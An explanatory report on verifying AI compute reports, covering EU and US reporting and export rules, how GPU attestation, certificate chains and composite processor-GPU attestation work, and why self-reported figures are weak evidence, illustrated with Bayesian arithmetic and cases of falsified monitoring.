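# Hardware Attestation and Self-Reported Data in the Verification of AI Compute Reports

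## Compute reports and signed statements from chips

A compute report states how much artificial-intelligence computing someone has done, on which chips, and where or for what purpose. "Compute" means processing power, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Governments care about compute because training an advanced AI model takes an enormous amount of it. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms because data centers and their power use are hard to hide, governments can restrict chip sales, and the number of operations can serve as a rough measure of what a model can do.

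The reporter is the company or state whose computing the report covers (technical papers also say "prover" or "attester"). The verifier is whoever has to accept or reject the report, such as a regulator, an auditor or a treaty body. The vendor designs the chip and certifies its keys; the main vendors are Nvidia, Intel and AMD. One company can be both a reporter and a vendor, since some large cloud companies now design their own chips.

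Nearly every figure in a compute report today is self-reported, meaning that its accuracy depends on people or software the reporter controls. Many recent chips can supply another kind of evidence, called an attestation. This is a statement about the chip's identity and the software loaded on it, which the chip signs with a secret key it holds.

### Who asks, and who supplies the figures

The European Union has the most developed reporting duty. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as potentially posing "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes how providers report compute. Providers of general-purpose models must as a rule document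 the compute, training time and energy used for each model, and hand over the documentation on request. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the threshold or they expect it to. The notification must state the estimated compute and how it was estimated, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

These duties are now enforceable. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines. The Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, covering safety, security, copyright and training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that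 a provider risks a fine for an incorrect or misleading answer. The Office can therefore punish a provider for reporting a false compute figure, but it has no meter of its own to detect one.

The United States imposed a comparable duty for a little over a year. Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report training runs above a set size and companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster with a theoretical speed above 10^20 FLOP per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari fairly concludes that the order showed an administration can run such a scheme, but that nobody found out how accurate the reports would be if a company had reason to cheat.

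The United States now has an export rule on remote access to AI chips, which in practice means renting the computing power of chips in someone else's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, put it into force on 19 November 2026. Anyone who supplies advanced AI chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that the centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at an "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP) of 12,000,000, at one site or across several linked sites. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS is taking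 comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The limit is therefore equivalent to about 750 H100s. This limit applies to speed, whereas the European threshold applies to the total computation accumulated over months. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would take a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, while a cluster at the old American limit of 10^20 FLOP per second would take about three days.

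The export rule relies on information from companies that want to sell or rent chips. The exporter must obtain from the data centre an account of its checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if the data centre cannot or will not give enough information, the rule presumes that the exporter knew of the restricted use. The rule also requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned users. Exporters who rely on the exemption must file monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these reports must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

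Britain has no statutory duty, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. Ansari finds that all three jurisdictions rely on self-reported compute figures. None has an independent technical way to check that a declared figure is right or that a developer has declared every run.

Ansari describes several international proposals that would require more: an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a scheme of chip registries with hard caps on FLOP. As of April 2026, all were ideas or early-stage negotiating positions, so no state yet supplies figures under them. A state in such a treaty would report to its rivals. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, argues that an agreement to restrict dangerous AI cannot work without verification,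 because each side has strong reasons to cheat, and stronger ones if it suspects the others are cheating. This incentive to cheat is the main reason treaty designers turned to evidence from the chip itself.

### How a chip signs a statement

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, has trained a model on 8,000 H100s, and a regulator wants to know what firmware (built-in control software) one of those chips is running.

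The firmware is too long to send and read each time, so the chip supplies a *hash* of it, which is a short string of characters computed from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. If Nvidia's approved firmware hashes to a string that begins 7c1e and Larkfield's chip returns one that begins b402, the chip has loaded different firmware.

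Larkfield could simply type 7c1e into a form, so the chip adds a *digital signature* to its statement. It produces the signature with a private key that stays inside the chip, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If Larkfield altered a single character of the signed statement before it reached the regulator, the check would fail. A valid signature shows only which key signed the text, so the text could still be false.

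The regulator still has to know that the key belongs to a genuine H100 and not to a laptop in Larkfield's office. A *certificate chain* shows this. Without the chain, as Gloria Z puts it, "all we know is that some key signed the hash." Nvidia signs a certificate for a key, that key signs a certificate for the next, and so on down to the key in the chip. The regulator can check every link, starting from Nvidia's published key.

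Larkfield might also have saved a valid signed statement in March, changed the firmware in April, and sent the March statement in May. To prevent such a replay, the regulator first sends a *nonce*, a fresh random number, and the chip includes it in the text it signs. The regulator can then detect the March statement because it contains the wrong number or none.

All this depends on whatever computes the hash. When a chip starts up, each layer of software typically hashes the next one before handing over control, and the chip combines the hashes in a protected register, so the final value depends on all the layers and their order. The first layer and the circuits that guard the key form the *root of trust*, which the regulator has to trust because nothing beneath it can check it. A flaw there could let the chip record 7c1e while it loaded b402.

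The regulator may also want to run its own program on Larkfield's machines, such as one that adds up the hours each chip has worked. Larkfield's administrators control those machines, so they could ordinarily read or change the program. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the usual method, in which the processor encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it.

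A *confidential virtual machine* is an entire virtual computer, including its operating system, that runs inside a TEE, so the regulator's program can run on it without being rewritten. The software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones can normally read everything in their memory, but with a confidential virtual machine it handles only encrypted data. AMD and Intel build this feature into their server processors. The H100 also has a confidential mode, with its own keys and certificates, that encrypts traffic between the processor and the accelerator.

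The regulator starts an attestation by sending a nonce. The chip signs a statement that contains its identity, the hashes of its software and the nonce, and Larkfield passes the result on with the certificates. The regulator checks the chain, the signature and the nonce, then compares the hashes with the reference values, the fingerprints that approved software should produce. A verifier gains nothing by filing attestations that nobody looks at, and Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry body that writes many of the standards, says that something must depend on the outcome.

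The word "attestation" is confusing because lawyers and compliance officers also use it for a company's written assurance. The American export rule includes attestations of this kind. In some cases, a chip factory may attest to the characteristics of a finished chip. Such a document does not involve a key in the chip and is self-reported data.

### A fingerprint and a quantity

"Measurement" is more confusing, because in computer security it means a hash of code or settings, recorded by the device, while elsewhere it means finding out how much of something there is. Gloria Z defines a measurement as "the hardware's reading of some component of the state", which a newcomer could mistake for a meter reading, although the passage is about hashes. It is safer to say "software measurement" for the hash and "reading" for a measured quantity such as power, utilisation or a count of operations.

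Larkfield's report to the regulator might contain both.

| Entry | Value | What it is | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | H100, with Nvidia's certificates | Signed identity | The chip |
| Firmware | 7c1e… | Software measurement | The chip, at start-up |
| Number of chips | 8,000 | Count | Larkfield's inventory |
| Length of training | 30 days | Reading | Larkfield's scheduling software |
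| Average utilisation | 40% of peak speed | Reading | Larkfield's monitoring software |
| Training compute | 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Calculation | Larkfield's engineers |
| Site | Johor, Malaysia | Declaration | Larkfield's management |

The training total is the product of the three entries above it and the H100's peak speed, and it is just under the European threshold. If the average utilisation were 50%, the total would be 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP and the model would fall into the stricter class. The firmware fingerprint is 7c1e in both cases, and it would be the same if the chips had been idle all month.

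The chips' signatures cover only the first two rows of such a report, not the 8.2 × 10^24 figure, though the phrase "hardware-signed measurements" at the top may suggest otherwise. A fingerprint can lend a reading some support if approved software takes the reading inside a TEE and the signature covers the result, but Larkfield's monitoring software meets neither condition. A counter built into the chip to meter operations for a regulator would be better still, but Ansari classes that as a research and development problem with no working prototypes.

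### What the verifier has to ask

The regulator reviewing Larkfield's report has five questions to settle in order, because most of the answers are of little use without the earlier ones.

The certificate chain and the nonce are evidence of whether the chip is genuine. If it isn't, the fingerprint came from an unknown device and there is no point in reading further.

The software measurement identifies the software Larkfield is running, provided the regulator has reference values to compare it with and some reason to trust the software they represent. The Trusted Computing Group observes that a hash is meaningful only once it is tied to something real, such as an audit of the code. Without that, the regulator cannot tell from the hash what Larkfield's program does.

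The evidence of how much work a chip did consists of readings rather than fingerprints, and the regulator has to ask what produced each reading and who could have altered it.

A chip's signature is equally valid from Johor and from Shenzhen, so it doesn't show where the chip is. Location hardly matters for the European threshold, but export control depends on it. The Chip Security Act, a proposed American law, deals with locating exported chips.

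Valid attestations do not prove that a report is complete. Erben and colleagues distinguish two ways a provider could escape the European rules. It could understate the compute of a run that it declares, or it could leave a run out altogether. Larkfield could own 12,000 chips and send valid attestations from only 8,000. The regulator would find no bad signatures from the other 4,000, because nobody would have requested signatures from them.

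## Why self-reported data is not accepted as proof

Larkfield itself supplies five of the seven entries in its report, and a careful regulator would not accept any of the five as proof. The regulator should treat a company with a spotless record the same way, because that company would also be reporting on itself.

### Four grades of report

The 40% average utilisation figure summarises 30 days of arithmetic on Larkfield's chips. To produce it, people or programs took readings, stored them, averaged them and sent the result to the regulator. Whoever controls those steps can change the figure, so it makes sense to grade a report by who controls them.

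| Kind of report | How the utilisation figure reaches the regulator | What Larkfield would have to do to falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement | An employee types it into a form | Type a different number |
| Operator's telemetry | Monitoring software on Larkfield's servers collects and sends it | Edit the software, its inputs or its logs |
| Unsigned chip counter | A circuit in the chip counts, and software on Larkfield's servers reads the count | Change the count on its way out of the chip |
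| Signed reading | The chip counts, and signs the result before it leaves | Extract the key, or subvert the chip's circuits or firmware |

Telemetry is the stream of readings that monitoring software sends automatically. Larkfield's administrators run the server and can make the software send whatever they like, even though timestamped readings every few seconds look more objective than a form. Fleet-monitoring services such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence start from such software.

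Counters inside the chip make reports more accurate but only slightly more trustworthy. The H100 already counts floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips. But Ansari points out that software reads these counters through firmware interfaces, and engineers designed them for debugging, without considering a hostile owner. The owner may therefore be able to alter a correct count before it reaches the regulator.

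The grade depends as much on who controls the evidence as on the technology. If Larkfield rented its chips from an unrelated cloud company, that company's billing records would show the chip-hours, and Larkfield could not edit the records. Ansari rates these records as usable today, though they don't cover machines Larkfield owns or rents elsewhere. If Larkfield had designed its own chips and certified their keys, a signed reading would be only slightly better evidence than the form, because Larkfield would control both the signature and the means of checking it.

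### The argument for rejection

The case against accepting a self-reported figure is strongest when the reporter controls the reporting path, the reporter may gain from a false figure, and a false figure looks like a true one. It weakens if any of these conditions is missing. Had Larkfield declared 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have put it in the stricter European class, the regulator could reasonably have believed the figure, because few companies lie to take on extra duties. Larkfield actually declared 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, which could easily be an honest company's true figure but could also be a number chosen by a dishonest one.

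Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the argument exact. Let C mean that the company complies and R that the regulator receives a compliant-looking report. Then

P(C | R) = P(R | C) × P(C) / [P(R | C) × P(C) + P(R | not C) × P(not C)]

Suppose that 90 of every 100 companies like Larkfield comply. The other ten know what a compliant report looks like, so all 100 send one. The formula gives 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or a 90% probability that Larkfield complies, which is the same as before the regulator read the report. A longer report would not change this if a non-compliant company could also have written it.

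A check that every honest company passes, but only one cheat in ten passes, raises the probability of compliance to about 98.9%, because 90 of the 91 companies that pass are honest. The check multiplies the odds of compliance by ten, from 9:1 to 90:1, because an honest company is ten times as likely to pass as a cheat. This multiplier is called the *likelihood ratio*. It is one for a self-reported figure that any cheat can copy, so such a figure doesn't change the odds.

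A second check of the same strength would bring the odds to 900 to 1 only if it failed independently of the first. Two logs from the same Larkfield server are barely better than one, because the same person could falsify both.

Real checks also sometimes fail honest companies. If 5% of honest companies fail, a company that passes is still almost as likely to be honest as before (98.8%). But for every nine cheats the check catches, it also flags four or five innocent companies, so about a third of the companies it flags have done nothing wrong. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes steps of rising severity for ambiguous findings. The verifier would begin by asking for clarification and could go on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the cluster or partial penalties.

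It is hard to know how many cheats a check misses, and this can't be inferred from its performance on honest companies. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training from power and network readings with 95% accuracy in cooperative cloud settings, but adds that nobody has systematically tested them on operators who disguise their work. The 95% figure therefore can't be used in the formula.

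### Why software cannot vouch for itself

A hash that a program reports for itself does not prove that the program is the approved version. Suppose a regulator approves monitoring software in advance, and Larkfield installs it. The program is meant to compute its own hash and send it to the regulator on request, but a doctored program can store the approved program's hash and send that instead.

The regulator could not rely on a second program to hash the first, because the operating system supplies the file that the second program reads. A modified operating system can supply a clean copy of the first program while running an altered one. A program that checks the operating system has the same weakness, because it depends on the layer below.

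The regress stops only at a component that Larkfield cannot change and that acts before the software it checks. Because doctored software may interfere with any inspection once it is running, a chip hashes its software layer by layer during start-up and needs a root of trust to take the first hash. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, advises designers to keep this root as small and simple as possible. In many systems the root starts from memory that nobody can rewrite, so engineers cannot easily patch a flaw in it. A root made of firmware is easier to repair but also easier to corrupt.

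A related feature, *secure boot*, prevents the chip from running any firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature. This keeps altered firmware off Larkfield's machines, but a remote regulator would still have only Larkfield's word that secure boot was on. The chip needs a private key to sign evidence that the regulator can check remotely. Ruiloba Portilla explains that this key must stay secret, because anyone who obtains it can forge the chip's attestations, whereas secure boot requires only that nobody overwrite the manufacturer's public key.

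### When the measured party held the instrument

Evidence from other fields suggests how much people distort readings when they can. The clearest figure comes from air pollution in China, where the central government rewarded local officials for meeting targets and suspected some of them of tampering with the monitors. It installed automatic monitors that published their readings in real time. *Can technology solve the principal-agent problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) made 654 statistical comparisons of readings before and after the switch, which cities made on different days. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of coarse dust and soot, rose by 35% immediately and stayed up.

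The air is unlikely to have become a third dirtier in city after city on the day the monitor arrived, so the older figures must have been about a quarter too low. Greenstone and colleagues attribute the shortfall to under-reporting. Online searches for face masks also rose, which suggests that residents learned something from the new readings. If Larkfield had understated its compute to the same degree, its true total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the European threshold.

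An example from the computing business is io.net, a network that rents out GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual kind of AI chip) belonging to many suppliers and pays the suppliers rewards. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* gives the April 2024 account of its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, who said that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect to collect rewards. That figure is itself self-reported, and it comes from an interested party, because investors had been asking whether io.net really had as many GPUs as it displayed and an attack was a convenient explanation. But io.net did admit that it had trouble telling real devices from spoofed ones.

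The company's documentation page, *Proof of Work*, describes its later remedy, an hourly test in which each device must solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing to solve and very little to check. The test also checks for the amount of memory that the supplier claimed, since a different card might solve puzzles at a similar speed. A machine without a suitable processor cannot solve the puzzle, so a pass is good evidence that one is connected. The test takes up to 15 minutes of the device's time every hour, and a pass gives no information about what the device did for the rest of the hour.

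In Volkswagen's case, by contrast, the measuring instrument was sound. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected an official emissions test and turned on the full emission controls only during the test. The cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. The official procedure was predictable enough for the software to recognise it from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, which regulators list in aQuote in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* notes that regulators uncovered the software only after independent analysis.

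A signed software measurement would not have exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. The cars were running the software Volkswagen intended, so every measurement would have matched the company's reference values. Attestation would have helped only if someone outside the company had examined the software behind those values.

The case closest to compute reporting is now before a court in New York. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York set out the charges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026). They concern a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sent many of the servers on to China without a licence and used false records to present the company as the end user. When the manufacturer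 audited the stock in August 2025, it was shown a warehouse of non-working replicas of its servers. Prosecutors say the scheme involved thousands of these dummies. Some were later presented at an inspection by the US Commerce Department, after surveillance cameras had recorded one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers.

That defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, as The Indian Express reports in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The charges against the other two remain allegations. One of them, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and the other is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Super Micro itself is not a defendant.

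A serial-number sticker is a statement by the company, so inspectors who check stickers in a warehouse are still relying on self-reported data, even though a visit seems much stronger than a form. If the inspectors had sent each server a nonce to sign, the replicas would have had no chip to sign it with. Somebody could still have relayed the nonce to the real servers in China for signing.

### What self-reporting has going for it

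Tax offices and financial regulators work mainly from what people and companies tell them. Self-reporting is a reasonable approach because it costs little, needs no special hardware, and covers chips of every age and make. A company can also report information that a chip cannot record, such as the purpose of a training run or the plans for the next one.

The law gives companies a reason to be truthful. Suppose a false figure would save Larkfield €10 million and the chance of discovery is 5%. A fine would then have to exceed €200 million to make lying unprofitable on average. In the Bayesian calculation, penalties raise the starting probability that a company is honest. If they deter most cheats, the regulator may begin at 99% instead of 90%. But penalties don't help the regulator tell the remaining cheats from the honest companies, and they stop deterring if nobody has a realistic chance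 of discovering the lie. Volkswagen had been selling its cars for years before it agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

Audits can supply that chance, depending on who pays for them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit for particulate matter, when the true share was 59%. Even if every plant that failed was over the limit, only 41 of every 93 that passed were within it, so passing an audit raised the probability that a plant complied by at most three percentage points, from 41% to 44%.

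That finding comes from a two-year field experiment in which the researchers also changed the audit market for some plants to give their auditors a reason to be accurate. Duflo and colleagues report that these auditors were more truthful and falsely passed far fewer plants, and that the plants cut their pollution. This is the best evidence in favour of audited self-reporting. The change didn't require tamper-proof meters in the chimneys, but it did require stopping the plants from choosing and paying their own auditors.

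Whistleblowers can reveal violations that signatures miss. Larkfield's 4,000 undeclared chips would never send the regulator a bad signature, but the people who installed them or pay their electricity bill could report them. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their success depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also expect whistleblowing and staff interviews to work well, because they have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claim.

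### Declarations as claims to be tested

Designers of verification schemes accept most of the argument against treating self-reported data as proof, but they still begin by asking the reporter for figures. Baker and colleagues propose a framework, adapted from the International Atomic Energy Agency's, in which organisations with large computing clusters would confidentially declare what they own and what they have used it for. The verifier would then check that the declarations are correct and complete.

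For Larkfield, the verifier has four tasks: to establish that the company did the training it declared, to establish that this training obeyed the rules, to look for undeclared work on the declared chips, and to look for undeclared chips. The second task is separate from the first because a company can break a rule without lying. Larkfield might openly declare that it had released a model and hope that nobody noticed the missing approval. A cheat will exploit whichever task the verifier does worst, so Baker and colleagues treat the whole scheme as roughly as strong as the weakest of the four.

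A declaration gives the regulator specific claims to test. Without one, the regulator would have to work out from scratch what Larkfield owns. With a list of 8,000 chips, it can draw a sample, and if 5% of the entries are false, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Larkfield also has to commit to the list before it knows which entries the regulator will pick. Sampling the list cannot reveal chips that Larkfield left off it, so finding undeclared chips is a separate task.

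When a party has a duty to declare, its silence can also count against it. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. The American rule on remote access already includes a similar commercial presumption, against exporters whose customers will not answer questions.

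Scher and Thiergart pair declarations with physical access. A country would report where its AI chips are, and inspectors would visit, count them and install cameras to check that they stayed there. Each data centre would keep a register of its work. Once the verifier had confirmed enough of the entries, the operator could argue that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

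### An attestation is also a self-report

A sceptic could object that attestation is still self-reporting, since the chip belongs to Larkfield, sits in Larkfield's building and signs statements about itself. Baker and colleagues also describe the approach this way, writing that the reporter's chips "help verify their own compliance".

The objection is right that Larkfield is still the one reporting, but self-reported data was rejected because the reporter could alter it. Although Larkfield owns the chip, if the design works as intended it cannot read the private key or rewrite the component that takes the first hash, so it cannot make the chip sign a false fingerprint. The regulator now has to trust the chip's defences and the vendor that certified the key instead of Larkfield's staff, which is an improvement only if both deserve more trust than Larkfield does.

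The same signature from the same chip can be strong evidence or none, depending on who holds the chip. If one cheat in a thousand could forge an attestation, a valid one multiplies the odds that the holder is honest by a thousand. If every cheat can extract keys in a laboratory, the multiplier is one, and the attestation is no better evidence than an unsigned report. Baker and colleagues therefore ask for hardware that at least shows when it has been tampered with, backed by random inspections to check for the signs. They expect that attackers could defeat the versions now on sale.

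### Cooperative companies and rival governments

How much self-reporting a verifier can tolerate depends on whom it is dealing with. Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as a level that a verifier might accept. A European regulator that already believes nine in ten companies comply would have that confidence before reading any reports, and could sensibly focus on spot checks and on keeping penalties credible. Larkfield has assets to fine and employees who can talk to a journalist or a court. In such a setting, Ansari would accept the existing chip counters, adapted for the purpose, at least in the near term.

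Verification between rival governments requires stronger evidence than verification within one country. A state that gives its rival even odds of complying needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 to reach 90% confidence, and 99 to reach 99%. The safeguards that make self-reporting tolerable domestically also fail, because a government can order a company to lie, suppress the whistleblower, and fund the laboratory that attacks the chip. For such agreements, Ansari favours monitoring the AI chip with a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, but nobody has yet built one to that standard.

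*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares the position of rival states to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who would both gain from cooperating fail to do so because neither can rely on the other. Satellites and spies can show a rival's power plants and building sites without its consent, but learning much about the computations in its data centres requires its help. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing if they adopted them today, but could after about five years of serious work.

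Scher and Thiergart also assume that the adversary is a well-resourced state, but they are more hopeful about the short term because inspectors can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Their solution requires governments to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings. Harack and colleagues consider this conflict between openness and security the central political difficulty for some agreements.

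Export control falls between the two settings. The American government can prosecute an executive in California, but it has much less power over a warehouse in Southeast Asia. The dummy servers suggest that companies, like governments, may go to great lengths to deceive an inspector. The alleged motive for filling a warehouse with replicas was sales revenue, with billions of dollars at stake. A regulator deciding whether a company counts as cooperative should therefore consider how much the company could gain from a false report, as well as its record.

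## Obtaining and checking an attestation from an AI chip

Suppose the regulator picks one of Larkfield's H100s and asks for proof of its identity and firmware. Nvidia supplies software for this check but publishes little about what happens inside the chip. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, therefore reconstructed the procedure on a server with eight H100s. They intercepted the certificates and reports as they passed through Nvidia's software, so they observed that part directly. For the steps inside the chip, they relied on Nvidia's patents, talks and open-source code. Those sources differ on which of two internal processors produces the attestation, but Gu and colleagues point out that the verifier has to trust both either way.

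### One check, step by step

The check starts in a confidential virtual machine on Larkfield's server, with the H100 assigned to it. A program inside this machine collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies two, one for the attestation key, which signs reports, and one for the device key, which identifies the individual chip. The other three come from Nvidia's driver, the software an operating system uses to control the GPU. They belong to the Nvidia authority that certified the chip, to the chip model, and to Nvidia's root key, at the top of the chain.

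A doctored driver could supply a consistent certificate chain that ends in a root key Larkfield created. The program guards against this by replacing the supplied root with its own copy of Nvidia's. It then checks the signatures up to that root and queries an online Nvidia service to see whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.

If the chain passes, the program requests a report and sends a nonce, which is 32 bytes long according to Intel's guide to GPU attestation (2026). The H100's report contains 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. Another block of data identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the card. The GPU signs the report with its attestation key, and the program checks the signature with the public key in the attestation certificate. It also checks that the nonce is the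 one it sent.

The program then uses the two version numbers to fetch two files of reference values from Nvidia, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, and checks Nvidia's signatures on those files as well. It compares the hashes with the permitted values in those files. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to a "ready" state, in which it accepts work.

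The version numbers in the report determine which reference files the program fetches for this comparison. An H100 running old firmware with a known flaw would therefore pass, as long as Nvidia still published the reference values for that firmware. To prevent this, the regulator has to set its own minimum versions. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, include such a minimum in their draft guidance for MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government. Intel's sample rules are stricter and accept only one named version each of the driver and the VBIOS.

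### A signing key that depends on the firmware

The H100 derives its attestation key partly from its firmware, which prevents doctored firmware from simply filling in the approved hashes.

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret into fuses in the chip. At start-up, the chip mixes this secret with the hashes of specific firmware to produce the attestation key:

attestation key = f(fused secret, firmware hashes)

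The function f returns the same key whenever it is given the same two inputs, and an unrelated key if either input changes. The device key, which never changes, then signs a certificate for the public half of the new attestation key.

Suppose the chip derives key A when it runs the approved firmware, 7c1e, but Larkfield manages to load b402 instead. The chip now derives key B. The altered firmware can write 7c1e into its report, but it can't compute key A, because only a protected processor inside the chip can read the fused secret. If Larkfield sends the report with the old certificate for key A, the signature check fails. If it sends a new certificate for key B, the false entry conflicts with the firmware identifier in that certificate. Intel's result format has a separate entry for whether that identifier matches.

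Secure boot would normally stop Larkfield from loading its own firmware, so b402 is more likely an older Nvidia release or the result of a flaw in the start-up code. An ordinary update also changes the key, so a new key does not by itself indicate tampering.

### Attesting the processor and the GPUs together

The checking program that the regulator has relied on so far runs on Larkfield's own server, so the regulator also needs evidence about that program and the driver beneath it. The GPU's signature covers neither. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security firm CENSUS's account of tests on Google Cloud, explains that the GPU's report covers the firmware that the driver loads but not the driver itself. A malicious driver could therefore interfere with the encrypted connection to the GPU while the GPU's report showed nothing wrong. Evidence about the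 driver must come from the server's main processor, which signs hashes of the software in the confidential virtual machine.

A *composite attestation* covers both the processor and the GPUs. In Intel's version, software on Larkfield's server collects separate sets of evidence from the processor and the GPUs and sends them to an Intel service called Trust Authority. Intel checks the processor's evidence and forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. It then includes Nvidia's signed result in its own. One request can cover up to eight GPUs, as many as a typical AI server holds.

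Two valid sets of evidence can come from different machines. Larkfield could run the regulator's approved program on server A, whose GPU has altered firmware, and take the GPU evidence from an idle, unaltered H100 in server B. Every signature would be valid, so the regulator would wrongly conclude that its program was supervising a genuine GPU with approved firmware. Requiring the same nonce in both sets of evidence would not prevent this, because Larkfield could pass the nonce on to server B.

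The regulator therefore needs proof that the processor and the GPUs are *bound*, meaning that they belong to one machine and work together. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for composite results. Its authors, who work at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, submitted it as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. They may change or replace the draft at any time. The format includes an optional entry for whether all the components are provably bound, with the possible values "true", "false" and "unknown". A careful verifier would treat a missing entry like "unknown" and reject the result. Intel's sample of a composite result includes a verdict on each GPU but not this entry.

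In its April 2025 tests, CENSUS had to link the two attestations by hand because Intel's composite service did not work on Google Cloud. The client, standing in for the regulator, sent a nonce. The server created a new certificate, and the processor signed a statement containing the nonce and the certificate's hash. The client then opened an encrypted connection, confirmed that the server was using the same certificate, and received the GPU's result over that connection. This showed that the result came through the attested virtual machine. But the server chose the nonce for the GPU, so the client had to trust that the server's software had requested a fresh report.

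Spina and colleagues would close that gap by calculating the GPU's nonce from the same inputs as the processor's, including the regulator's random number and the public key of the encrypted connection. The regulator can repeat the calculation and check whether the GPU's report contains the right nonce. The approved software on server A must still take the report from the same GPU to which it sends work. It can do so because, as Gu and colleagues found, the driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret at start-up and derive from it all the keys that protect their traffic.

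The public key also prevents Larkfield from showing the regulator valid evidence from a genuine machine while a different machine handles the connection. Spina and colleagues warn that much ordinary network equipment defeats this protection, because it decrypts traffic and encrypts it again on the way to the server. The regulator would then see the equipment's public key instead of the attested machine's.

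A composite result describes the machine only at the moment of the check. Kostal and colleagues assume that the machine's components stay the same afterwards, so operators must block any attempt to plug in a new GPU while it is running. If the hardware changes, the whole machine needs a new attestation.

### From one GPU to a cluster

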